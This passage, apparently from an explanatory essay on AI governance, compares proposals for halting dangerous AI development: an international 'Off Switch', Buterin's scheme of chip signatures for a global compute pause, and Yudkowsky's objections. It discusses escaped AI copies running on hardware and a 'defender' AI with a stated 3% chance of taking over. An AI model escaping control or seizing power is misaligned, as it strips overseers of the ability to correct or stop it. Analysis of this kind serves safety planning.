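An international agreement could reduce the need for a defender by stopping people from building the most dangerous systems. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI development. Governments would then halt that development worldwide, possibly for decades, until researchers understood how to continue safely. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control, misuse and war as low under this plan, but admit that it is hard to carry out and isn't a complete strategy.

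Buterin prefers a shorter pause, to be used only if liability rules aren't enough. He wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI shows signs of causing a catastrophe. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The signatures would work for all such chips or none, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines while keeping their own running.

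If one of the three bodies withheld its signature, every escaped copy on such a chip would stop within a week, even in a hostile country. Nobody would have to find the copies, break into anything or trust a defender AI. But hospitals, companies and the agency's own AI would lose the use of these chips too. Copies on consumer computers or on chips sold before the rule would keep running, and a fast-spreading AI could do a lot of damage in a week.

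Yudkowsky objects that restraint by the leading developers only delays the danger, because weaker and weaker actors become able to build a catastrophic AI as chips and algorithms improve, unless progress in both stops everywhere. Buterin accepts that his proposed pause would only be a delay, but thinks a year of emergency work could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. He also warns that governments usually exempt their militaries from safety rules, although he considers militaries the most likely source of a disaster.

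Enforcing any limit requires some of the powers that a defender would have. Governments have to monitor chips and data centres and be able to deal with a country that refuses to comply. As long as dangerous training takes thousands of chips in one place, human inspectors can do much of this work. If such training ever takes only a few ordinary machines, enforcement will start to resemble the mass surveillance Bostrom describes, and governments may want a powerful AI to run it.

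An imperfect limit can still change the agency's decision. The limited defender in the earlier example had a 3% chance of taking over and halved the outside risk. If an agreement reduced the outside risk from 10% to below about 5.8%, deploying the defender would do more harm than good.
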